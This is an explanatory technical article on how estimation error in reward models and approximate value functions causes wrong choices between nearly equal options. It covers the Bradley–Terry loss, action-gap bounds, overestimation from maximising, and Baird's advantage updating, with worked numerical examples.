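# Why reward models trained on pairwise preferences struggle to resolve small value differences

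## What do value functions and reward models estimate, and how are they used to choose?

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to a language model's responses. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI system has picked the better one. They then use the scores to choose among new responses or to train the language model further. Algorithms from the older field of approximate dynamic programming choose in much the same way. They estimate how much future reward each available action will bring and take the action with the highest estimate. Both methods can choose the worse of two options that are nearly equally good, because the difference between them can be smaller than the errors in the estimates.

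### Values in a small decision problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn how to act from rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example small enough to solve by hand, a column of five cells. An agent (the system that makes the decisions) starts in one of the three inner cells and moves up or down one cell at a time. The run stops when the agent reaches the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

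The state is the cell where the agent stands, and the actions are up and down. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy here is to go down every time.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward on the next move counts in full, a reward on the second move is multiplied by γ, one on the third by γ², and so on. An agent that goes straight down from the middle cell collects its reward on the second move, so with γ = 0.9 the trip is worth 0.9.

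That 0.9 is the value of the middle cell under the always-down policy. A value function gives, for every state, the expected total future reward when the agent follows a given policy from there. If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose each move, it will sometimes leave by the wrong end and often waste moves, so the middle cell is worth only about 0.38.

An action value, written Q, is the expected total future reward of taking one particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. (Subtracting the value of the state from it gives the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice.) These are the action values in the column for the always-down policy with γ = 0.9:

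| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Lower | 0.81 | 1 |

An agent that goes up from the middle cell can still turn around and loses only two moves, so the true difference in value between the two actions, the gap, is 0.171. With γ = 0.99 the gap would shrink to about 0.02, and with γ = 1, as Murphy points out, both actions have exactly the same value, so the agent can't use the values to choose between them.

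Acting greedily means taking the action with the highest action value. This helps even when the values are those of a poor policy. For the coin-tossing agent in the middle cell, going down is worth about 0.60 and going up about 0.15, so an agent acting greedily on those values would go down, which is the right choice. Murphy gives the general result, known as the policy improvement theorem, that acting greedily on a policy's true values produces a policy at least as good in every state. Alternating between computing the values and acting greedily on them eventually reaches the best policy. However, the theorem assumes that the values are exact.

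### When there are too many states for a table

Six numbers cover the whole column. Dynamic programming finds numbers like these by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. When each action leads to one known next state, the rule for the best policy's values is

V(state) = the largest, over all actions, of [immediate reward + γ × V(next state)].

Value iteration starts from arbitrary guesses and repeatedly applies this rule to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the true values when γ is below 1.

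A table quickly becomes impractical. If twenty features describe a state and each can take ten settings, the table needs 10²⁰ rows. Approximate dynamic programming replaces the table with a function that has a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as approximating the optimal cost (control engineers use costs where others use rewards) and then applying dynamic programming to the approximation.

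A set of lecture notes, *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, sets out a standard version, fitted Q-iteration:

1. Collect samples, each recording a state, an action, the reward or cost that followed, and the next state.
2. For each sample, compute a target: the immediate reward plus γ times the best action value that the current function gives for the next state.
3. Fit the function to these targets by ordinary regression.
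4. Go back to the second step with the new function.

In one project described in the notes, a real car learned to follow a course this way. A small neural network estimated the action values, steering was a choice among five angles, and all the data came from actual driving.

The method introduces approximation error, the difference between an estimated value and the true one. Some of this error comes from having too few samples. Some comes from the function's limited flexibility, since changing a parameter to fix the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. And because the targets in the second step contain the function's own earlier estimates, errors in those estimates carry over into new ones.

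The notes give an example, due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which this last effect makes the estimates diverge. Two states both have a true value of 0, and both lead to the second state. The function has a single parameter w, and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. If w starts at 1 and γ = 0.9, the target for each state is 1.8. The least-squares fit to those targets is w = 1.08 (the notes print 1.2, which looks like a slip), which is further from the correct value of 0, and each repetition increases the error. Weighting each state by the time the agent spends in it fixes this case, but according to the notes, the fix doesn't extend to more general kinds of function.

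When some estimates are too high and others too low, taking the largest tends to pick one that is too high. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) cite a 1993 warning by Thrun and Schwartz that taking the maximum could compound the errors of a fitted value function.

### From comparisons to a reward model

For a language model, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model itself is the policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods simplify further by treating each prompt as a separate problem with one choice and one reward. No states follow the response, so its action value is just its reward.

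The problem is hard because nobody can observe this reward. The bottom of the column has a reward of 1 by definition, but a paragraph of advice doesn't come with a number for its quality. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this in three stages. Developers first take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good responses written by people. They then collect people's comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. Developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

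Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training data include the prompt, the two responses and a label for the preferred one. They don't include how strongly the annotator preferred it, or whether the name or the caveat decided the choice.

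Developers usually build the scoring network from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt and the response and produces an output at each token (a word or piece of a word). *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which uses only the output at the response's last token as the score.

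Scores and labels are different kinds of thing, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that if two responses have rewards r1 and r2, an annotator prefers the first with probability

σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probability.

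The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label the annotator actually gave:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the network scores the Ramaphosa answer at 1.7 and the Zuma answer at 1.2. The difference between the scores, called the predicted margin, is 0.5. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.622 that an annotator would choose the Ramaphosa answer, and the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. Training adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, which here means raising the first score relative to the second. It repeats this over the dataset, one batch of pairs at a time. If training adjusted only the last layer, it would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

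The main argument for the Bradley–Terry assumption is that it supplies a workable loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it deliberately minimal and says that adopting it does not mean claiming human values are literally a single number. The preference labels have weaknesses too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that they are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

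A reward model also has approximation error, even though it doesn't build estimates on earlier estimates. It is trained on a finite number of noisy labels and must generalize to responses nobody has compared. In Zhao's example, annotators often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. The network may then learn to reward length itself, in which case it will score padded answers too high.

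### Two ways to use the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n selection. The language model draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This greedy choice from a random shortlist leaves the language model unchanged. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, report that the method is widely used but, according to recent theory, vulnerable to flaws in the reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one reward model and three language models, the average score of the selected response kept rising as n grew, while the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell.

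The other use is reinforcement learning. Here the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Developers don't let it chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model from the imitation stage, because a language model far from its starting point may produce responses on which the scores mean little. The quantity to maximize is

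average score − β × (distance from the reference policy),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the price of moving.

This doesn't look like a comparison between options, but it turns into one. Zhao derives the policy that maximizes the expression for a given prompt: it multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Divide the result for one response by the result for another, and the rescaling drops out:

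new odds = old odds × e^((r1 − r2)/β).

So the change in the relative probability of two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. With β = 0.25, the margin of 0.5 from the example multiplies the probability of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer by about 7.4. This ideal policy is the target of real training, which only approximates it because nobody can list every possible response.

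### The error that decides a choice

In the middle cell of the column, going down is worth 0.9 and going up is worth 0.729. A fitted function that gave 1.4 and 1.229 would overestimate both values by 0.5, but the greedy choice would still be correct. A function that gave 0.8 and 0.829 would be off by only 0.1 on each, but because the errors are in opposite directions, the agent would wrongly go up.

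Two scored responses behave the same way. If each estimate is the true quantity plus an error, then

predicted margin = true gap + (error on the first option − error on the second).

The choice goes wrong when the term in brackets has the opposite sign to the gap and is larger in magnitude. A fitted value function or reward model can therefore choose well despite large errors on every option, if those errors are nearly equal, and can choose badly despite small errors if the gap is smaller still. The choice depends on how large the error in the difference is compared with the gap, and on whether training can reduce that error.

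## When does estimation error hide the difference between two options?

Suppose two options have true values of 100.5 and 100.0. A system that estimates both values will pick the worse option whenever its error on that option exceeds its error on the better one by more than 0.5. How often this happens depends on the size of the errors and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

### The chance of a wrong choice

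Refitting the same function to a fresh sample of data changes its errors on the two options. We assume that these errors are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that each has mean 0 and standard deviation s. The errors are independent when ρ = 0 and always equal when ρ = 1.

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here comes to s² + s² − 2ρs². The difference between the errors therefore has standard deviation

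d = s√(2(1 − ρ)),

and the probability of a wrong choice is

P(wrong) = Φ(−gap / d),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With s = 2 and the gap of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference, d | Chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 4% |

The individual estimates are equally inaccurate in every row, but the choice is little better than chance at ρ = 0 and right about 96% of the time at ρ = 0.99.

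Each error is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for both options and cancels when the system compares them, and an option-specific part, which remains. When ρ is positive, the shared part has standard deviation s√ρ and each option-specific part has s√(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.99 these are 1.99 and 0.2. If the shared part's standard deviation were 50 instead, the chance of a wrong choice would still be 4%.

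Two options can easily share an error. A fitted function that overrates a state tends to overrate every action in it, and two actions that lead to similar next states will pick up similar errors from those states. A reward model may score all answers to one prompt too high because it misjudges the subject. But an undeserved bonus for length is option-specific if one answer is longer.

At ρ = 0.99, removing all the shared error would cut the typical error from 2 to 0.2 but wouldn't change any choices. At ρ = 0, there is no shared error to remove, so reducing the rate of wrong choices from 43% to 4% means cutting the option-specific error by a factor of ten. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, that takes a hundred times as much data.

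More data helps only if the errors average out to zero. If the fitting method consistently favours the worse option by an amount m, the chance of a wrong choice becomes Φ((m − gap) / d). With m = 0.7 and the same gap of 0.5, this chance is about 53% at ρ = 0 and 76% at ρ = 0.99. Whenever m is larger than the gap, the chance of a wrong choice rises as the random error falls, and it approaches 100% as d shrinks toward zero.

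### What a wrong choice costs

A wrong choice between options worth 100.5 and 100.0 loses 0.5, however large the errors behind it. The expected loss is therefore the gap multiplied by the chance of a mistake:

expected loss = gap × Φ(−gap / d).

The table shows this for independent errors with s = 2, so that d = 2.83.

| Gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 0.05 |
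| 0.5 | 43% | 0.21 |
| 2.1 | 23% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.002 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum expected loss of about 0.17d, at a gap of about 0.75d. Expected loss is lower at smaller gaps because each mistake loses less, even though mistakes are more common, and it is lower at larger gaps because mistakes are rare. The average loss is about the same for a gap of 0.5 as for a gap of 5, although the system chooses wrongly eleven times as often at the smaller gap.

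Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, reach the same conclusion for Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its action values after each observed step. They argue that the greedy policy is suboptimal only when the gap is about as large as the noise. "Only" is a little strong, because the loss is substantial over a wide range of gaps. In the table, a gap of 0.5 is less than a fifth of d and still produces almost half of the maximum loss. But they are right that a high rate of mistakes on close options doesn't by itself imply a large loss.

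*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) builds this reasoning into a training method. The method estimates the action values, then trains a classifier to pick the better action in each state. It weights each mistake by the estimated gap in value between the actions, rather than counting all mistakes equally as ordinary classification does, so near ties have less influence on training than states where the choice matters.

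A small loss in value can still mean complete failure at the task. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) gives the case of an agent whose only aim is to reach a goal. Suppose the goal is sixty moves away and gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. Going straight there is worth 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002, so an agent that never arrives loses only that much. Whoever sets the rewards and the discount factor has to make sure that differences that matter are large enough to detect despite estimation errors.

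### Action gaps across many states

A policy chooses actions in many states, and the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, called the action gap, varies from state to state. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Farahmand set out to explain why agents often perform almost optimally even when their value estimates are far off.

The argument needs no assumption about normal errors. If there are two actions and no action value is off by more than ε, the greedy choice can go wrong only where the gap is at most 2ε. Even if one estimate is too low by ε and the other too high by ε, they can't overturn a larger gap. What matters, then, is how many states have small gaps. Farahmand's condition limits their share:

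share of states with 0 < gap ≤ t is at most c × t^ζ, for every t > 0.

Here c is a constant, and the exponent ζ (zeta) describes how rare small gaps are. With ζ = 0 and c = 1, the condition rules nothing out. With ζ = 1 and c = 1, at most 10% of states, weighted by how often the best policy visits them, have a gap below 0.1, and at most 1% have a gap below 0.01.

The theorem follows in a few steps. Mistakes occur only where the gap is at most 2ε, each costs at most 2ε, and such states make up a share of at most c(2ε)^ζ. The average cost of a choice is therefore at most c(2ε)^(1+ζ). Adding up over time gives

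loss ≤ C × c × (2ε)^(1+ζ).

The factor C accounts for both the number of steps and the possibility that the greedy policy visits difficult states more often than the best policy does. It is at least 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, C = 10, ζ = 1 and c = 1, the theorem limits the loss to 0.4 for an error of 0.1 and to 0.004 for an error of 0.01, so reducing the error to one tenth reduces the bound to one hundredth. Without the gap condition, the same formula gives bounds of 2 and 0.2. If the greedy policy can reach states that the best policy never visits, C may be infinite, in which case the theorem doesn't limit the loss.

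Farahmand illustrates the effect by running value iteration on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. After k sweeps, the largest error in the action values had shrunk roughly in proportion to γ^k, and the loss of the greedy policy in proportion to about γ^(1.85k). At those rates, fifty sweeps reduce the error by a factor of about 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115. Some of this difference may come from shared error rather than the distribution of gaps, because repeated sweeps tend to even out the remaining error across states. The theorem uses only the largest error, so it can't separate the two effects.

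*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) discusses what exponent to expect when an agent learns offline, meaning from a fixed dataset. If there are finitely many states, there is a smallest positive gap. Once all errors are below half of that gap, every greedy choice is right, and the expected loss falls exponentially with more data. The smallest gap may be tiny, though, so it can take a lot of data before this fast decline starts. When states vary continuously, one action is usually better in one region and another action in the next. The gap is zero on the border between them and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it. The share of states with a gap below t is then proportional to t, which gives an exponent of 1.

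With an exponent of 1, the loss shrinks like the square of the error, so four times as much data halves the error and quarters the loss. Hu and colleagues tested this with fitted Q-iteration on an artificial problem with two actions and states spread over a square. They ran 70 trials at each sample size, from 64 to 512. On a log-log plot of loss against sample size, the slope was −0.96 ± 0.08, close to the predicted −1 and about twice as steep as the −0.5 from earlier analyses.

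In that experiment, a linear function could represent the true values exactly, so the error could keep shrinking. This isn't possible in many real problems. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) studies agents that estimate the values of states and use a predictive model to turn them into scores for actions. It derives a similar gap exponent and proves with a one-step example that no better exponent is possible in general. A separate example shows that persistent error in the scores can keep the policy's loss above zero.

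Poor coverage of the states can also hide the difference between two options. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a state that the best policy rarely reaches and the data cover just as rarely. A positive gap doesn't help there because the agent has almost no data from which to estimate it, so some loss is unavoidable.

The condition also requires a finite list of actions. If a steering angle can take any value, some angles are always almost identical to the best one, so the action gap is typically zero even when a single angle is best. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) therefore replaces the gap with a measure of how quickly the value drops as the action moves away from the best one. The difficult states are those where the value hardly drops.

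### When small losses add up

An agent can repeat a small mistake at every step. An intermediate result in Farahmand's proof shows that a greedy policy's total loss is exactly the discounted sum of the gaps at its wrong choices, where the gaps are measured using the best policy's action values.

In the column of five cells with γ = 0.99, the gap between down and up in the middle cell is about 0.02. (Short time steps also produce small gaps, because one brief action changes little.) Errors of 0.01 in opposite directions are enough to reverse the choice. If they do, and the agent still chooses correctly in the other cells, it moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one above and never reaches the reward. Each wrong move loses only 0.02 before discounting, but the agent makes one every second move, and the discounted losses add up to 0.99, the entire value of the middle cell.

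Singh and Yee worked out how large the total can be. Their result is a slightly tighter version of one by Bertsekas from 1987. Let V* be the value function of the best policy, and suppose that an estimate V̂ is within ε of it in every state. The agent knows the immediate rewards and the chances of reaching each next state, and acts greedily using V̂ for the values of those next states. Then in every state its loss is at most

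2γε / (1 − γ).

The proof is short:

1. Take the state where the greedy policy loses the most and write L for that loss. Let a be the best action there and b the action that the greedy policy takes.
2. Measured with V̂, b looks at least as good as a. Replacing V̂ with V* changes the value of each action by at most γε. So b is truly worse than a by at most 2γε, provided that the agent acts optimally from the next state on.
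3. The agent actually continues with the greedy policy. That costs at most L more from the next state on, which counts as γL now.
4. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

If the agent estimates action values directly, its estimates also include the immediate rewards, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee interpret these results as a loss of about twice the approximation error at each step. For ε = 0.1, the bound for state-value estimates is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99. For a reward model that picks one response to a prompt, γ = 0, so the loss is at most 2ε by the action-value bound.

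The loss reaches the bound only if the errors are as large as possible, in opposite directions, and matched to the gap at every step. *Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2022) shows how this can happen with a two-state example, whose rewards are adjusted here to reach the bound exactly for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.02 or move to state 2 for 0.2. State 2 pays 0.2 on every step forever. Both states have a true value of 2, but the agent estimates 2.1 for state 1 and 1.9 for state 2. Staying then looks worth 0.02 + 0.9 × 2.1 = 1.91, and moving looks worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.91. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it stays forever and collects a total of 0.2 instead of 2, so its loss is 1.8, which equals the bound.

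Li points out that this construction depends on ε. Halving the errors while keeping the same rewards makes moving look better by 0.09, so the loss falls from 1.8 to zero. The gaps in a real problem don't change with the errors, which is why Farahmand's bound can fall faster than Singh and Yee's.

The bound is even looser when the error is shared across states. Suppose that V̂ is too high by 50 in every state and that no action ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 900, but the actual loss is zero because every action's estimate rises by the same 45. The bound guarantees that small errors can't cause unlimited damage, but it is a poor prediction of how much a given policy will lose.

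### Errors that spread through the targets

Singh and Yee's bound assumes a given estimation error ε. In approximate dynamic programming, this error builds up through bootstrapping, which uses earlier estimates to compute new targets.

Computing ε directly requires knowing V*, but an algorithm can compute δ, the largest change that one more exact sweep of dynamic programming would make to its estimates. Singh and Yee cite a 1971 result by Porteus that ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). An error of δ in one state's target feeds into the target of the state before it, reduced by a factor of γ, and then into the one before that, so the total error can reach δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this for ε in the bound on loss gives a possible loss of 2γδ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, estimates that would change by at most 0.001 in another sweep could be wrong by 0.1 and lead to a loss of 19.8.

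Near ties also worsen the overestimation that comes from taking the largest estimate. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a state with n equally good actions, whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The largest estimate is then too high by an average of

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions, the average overestimate is two thirds of ε. If the best action's range of possible estimates lies entirely above all the others', the average error of the maximum is zero. This complicates the argument that mistakes between close options do little harm. When all the actions are equally good, the choice between them doesn't matter in that state, but the overestimate is largest, and the update passes it back to earlier states where the choice may matter.

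Thrun and Schwartz calculate how accurate the estimates must be to keep values in the right order. Their agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of a path, so values should rise as it gets closer. They assume that the agent has learned all the later values correctly and ask when the overestimate in a single update would upset this order. For a path of 10 steps with five actions, ε has to be below about 0.065. For 60 steps, it has to be below 0.0094, even with the most favourable discount factor. They call these worst-case settings, and exceeding the limit makes a wrong ordering likely but doesn't prove that every run will fail.

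In another experiment, a simulated robot with five actions had to learn to reach a goal around an obstacle. Even the best method failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. Ordinary noise could have caused some of those failures, because a high discount factor also shrinks the differences in value between actions. The learned values are more direct evidence of overestimation. With one type of network, they often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

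Fox and colleagues describe how estimation errors can hide even a large difference in value between two actions. If a bad action leads to a region where values are heavily overestimated, that action can look best. Counting small gaps near the current state would not reveal this risk, because the error comes from further along the path.

They add that an agent still gathering experience may correct the problem by itself. An inflated value leads the agent to visit that region, where new observations make its estimates more accurate and reduce the inflation. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot collect these observations. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, also warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on a suboptimal policy without any diagnostic indication.

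## What do baselines and advantage functions fix?

An agent that makes one poor move and then acts well usually still collects most of its future reward. The action values in a state therefore tend to be large and close together, especially when time steps are short or the discount factor is near 1.

### Why action values are often nearly equal

In *Advantage Updating*, Baird (1993) used a simple control problem to study the effect of short time steps. A point on a line has position x, and a controller sets its velocity u. Reward arrives at a rate of −(x² + u²) per unit of time, so the controller should bring the point to 0 without moving it too fast. With no discounting and very short time steps, the best velocity is −x and the value of a position is −x².

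Suppose the point is at x = 1, where the value is −1. If the controller holds it still for one time step of length δt and then acts optimally, it loses δt of reward and still has the same trip ahead, so waiting is worth about δt less than moving. When δt = 0.1, a 1% error in the value, or 0.01, is harmless. When δt = 0.001, the same error is ten times the difference between moving and waiting, so the controller will wait if the estimated value of waiting is 1% too high.

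In general,

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt × A(s, a),

where A is the advantage per unit of time. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that the part depending on the action shrinks in proportion to δt when the system is deterministic and its value function is smooth. During one step, the action can change the reward and the state only by amounts proportional to δt. A smooth value function then changes by an amount proportional to δt too. In the limit of continuous time, every action value equals V(s), and Q contains no information about which action is best.

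A discount factor near 1 makes the values larger without shrinking the gap between them. If an agent earns an average reward r̄ per step wherever it starts, every value contains the sum r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …, which is r̄/(1 − γ). The rest of the value depends on the state and stays bounded as γ approaches 1, provided that the starting state eventually stops mattering.

If an action earns 3 points less immediate reward than the best action but leads to the same next state, the gap between their values is 3 for any γ. When the average reward per step, r̄, is 1, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the values from around 100 to around 1,000. A 1% error then grows from about 1 to about 10, more than three times the gap.

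Short time steps and high discount factors often come together. If an agent acts ten times as often, γ has to rise from 0.9 to about 0.99 to keep the same horizon in seconds.

The problem also appears in trained networks. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured an average action gap of about 0.04 in the Atari game Seaquest, where the average state value was about 15. A 1% error in that value would be nearly four times the gap.

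### Subtracting what the actions share

An algorithm can subtract a baseline, which is any function of the state, from all the action values in that state without changing which action is best. If the baseline is the state's value, V(s), the result is the advantage.

When a function has limited flexibility, fitting a large term common to all the actions can create errors that differ between actions. Removing that term first helps because these errors, unlike an error shared by all the actions, don't cancel when the actions are compared.

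Suppose that state n has a value of 10n, that action a is always best, and that action b is always worth 2 less. A coarse approximator gives the same estimate to two neighbouring states, but it pairs the states differently for the two actions. For action a it averages states 2 and 3, and for action b it averages states 3 and 4. In state 3, this gives:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| True action value | 30 | 28 |
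| Fitted action value | 25 | 33 |
| Fitted advantage | 0 | −2 |

The fitted action values favour the wrong action by 8, only because the common term 10n changes between states. Subtracting the common term first leaves two constants, which the same approximator fits perfectly. The baseline can be rough. If it is wrong by up to 0.5 in each state, the fitted advantages are wrong by at most 0.5, too little to reverse a gap of 2.

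Dayan and Singh, in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*, make the same argument with a maze that charges a penalty for every move. The advantages there are typically −1, 0 or 1, while the values range up to the longest distance to the goal. They expect a neural network to represent the advantages more easily. (Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, use baselines to make their updates less random, and differential training fits the differences between states.)

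### How advantage updating works

Baird's algorithm stores a value V(x) for each state and an advantage A(x, u) for each action in it. He measures the advantage from the best action and divides it by the time step:

A(x, u) = [Q(x, u) − largest Q in state x] / δt.

The best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. In the example of the point at x = 1, the difference in value between waiting and moving shrinks as δt shrinks, but the advantage of waiting stays close to −1.

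Suppose that the agent takes action u in state x, receives a reward R over the step and arrives in state x′. Write Amax(x) for the largest stored advantage in x. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It computes a target for the advantage: Amax(x) + [R + γ^δt × V(x′) − V(x)] / δt.
2. It moves A(x, u) a fraction α of the way towards the target.
3. If this changes Amax(x), it changes V(x) by β/α times as much, where β is the learning rate for values.
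4. It picks a state and an action at random and subtracts a fraction ω of that state's largest advantage from the action's advantage.

If the point waits at x = 1 for a step of 0.001, the reward is −0.001 and the value doesn't change. With Amax = 0, the target is −0.001/0.001 = −1, which is the correct advantage.

The last step, normalisation, gradually brings the largest advantage in every state to zero. Without it, the first three steps can leave a large common term in A, because adding 50 to every advantage in a state wouldn't change the choice of action there. The approximator would then have the same difficulty with A that it had with Q.

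Baird proves that, for a finite table, the learning updates alone lead to an optimal policy and the normalising updates alone bring the largest advantages to zero. He leaves the proof for the combined algorithm to a later paper.

The first proof also shows that if β = αδt, the learning updates change V(x) + δt × [A(x, u) − Amax(x)] exactly as Q-learning changes Q(x, u). With a lookup table and those learning rates, advantage updating is therefore Q-learning with the values expressed differently. Any improvement over Q-learning has to come from function approximation or from other learning rates.

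### Baird's experiments

Baird compared the two algorithms on the moving-point problem, a linear-quadratic regulator. He represented V by one weight times x², and both Q and A by weighted sums of x², xu and u². These forms can represent the exact answers.

He ran 100 copies of each algorithm from random starting weights. Each update used a position drawn at random between −1 and 1, and half of the actions were random. He counted the updates until the average error in the policy (the constant k in u = −kx) fell below 0.001. He tuned the learning rates more carefully for Q-learning than for advantage updating.

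| Time step | Updates for Q-learning | Updates for advantage updating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 | 448 |
| 0.00001 | 1,032,482 | 216 | 4,780 |
| 0.0000003 | 34,678,545 | 216 | 160,549 |

In separate runs with a time step of 0.1, Baird added random noise to the rewards. Without noise, Q-learning took 239 updates and advantage updating took 235. At the highest noise level, Q-learning took 13,183 updates, about seven times as many as the 1,902 for advantage updating.

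In the abstract of the 1993 report, Baird claims a speed-up of more than 100,000 "when there is noise or small time steps". The results support this figure only for small time steps, and the ratio exceeded 100,000 only at the shortest one in the table. Baird averaged the Q-learning result for that time step over 10 copies instead of 100 because the runs took so long. The abstract of a conference paper, Baird (1994), *Reinforcement learning in continuous time*, is more accurate, giving a factor of 100,000 for small time steps and describing the algorithm only as "more resistant" to noise.

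The learning rates probably also explain much of the large ratios. These runs had no noise, and the fitted functions could represent the exact solution. The reward on each step is proportional to δt, so Q-learning needs roughly 1/δt updates to build up a value of size 1. Baird kept the learning rates for advantage updating constant at all the shorter time steps, so V could change much faster. The noise experiment tests more directly whether the method tolerates errors, and in it advantage updating did better by a factor of seven.

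Drawing positions at random also helped. At the shortest time step, 216 consecutive steps would last about 0.00006 units of simulated time. A controller following one continuous path could hardly move the point in that time, let alone cover the whole range of positions.

In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf tried a harder problem, in which a missile chases a plane in two dimensions. Each controls its own acceleration. The plane tries to maximise a reward that rises with the squared distance between them, and the missile tries to minimise it. Both are penalised for accelerating, the plane twice as heavily as the missile.

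Ordinary advantage updating was so unstable in this game that it gave no meaningful results. Harmon and colleagues therefore used a residual-gradient version, which uses gradient descent to reduce the squared error in the equations that define the stored functions. They compared it with ordinary and residual-gradient Q-learning at four time-step sizes from 0.05 to 0.00005, using ten random seeds each.

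After 40,000 updates, advantage updating had a smaller error in its policy weights than either form of Q-learning at every time-step size. It used a single learning rate throughout, while both forms of Q-learning used rates tuned separately for each size. The errors of Q-learning grew as the time step shrank, and at the shortest steps the best learning rate for one form was zero, which means that learning increased its error.

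In a run of several million updates, residual-gradient advantage updating learned the correct policy. Residual-gradient Q-learning never improved on its random starting weights, and the weights of ordinary Q-learning grew without limit. The two residual-gradient versions used the same kind of training, so the difference in their results is good evidence for storing advantages. Ordinary advantage updating also failed, which suggests that subtracting a baseline doesn't cure the instability of targets built from earlier estimates.

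### Advantages in deep networks

Tallec and colleagues adapted Baird's method to neural networks and called the result deep advantage updating. One network estimates V(s) and another produces a number Ā(s, a) for each action. The algorithm combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt × [Ā(s, a) − Ā(s, π(s))],

where π(s) is the action that the current policy takes. The bracket is automatically zero for that action, so the algorithm doesn't need normalising updates.

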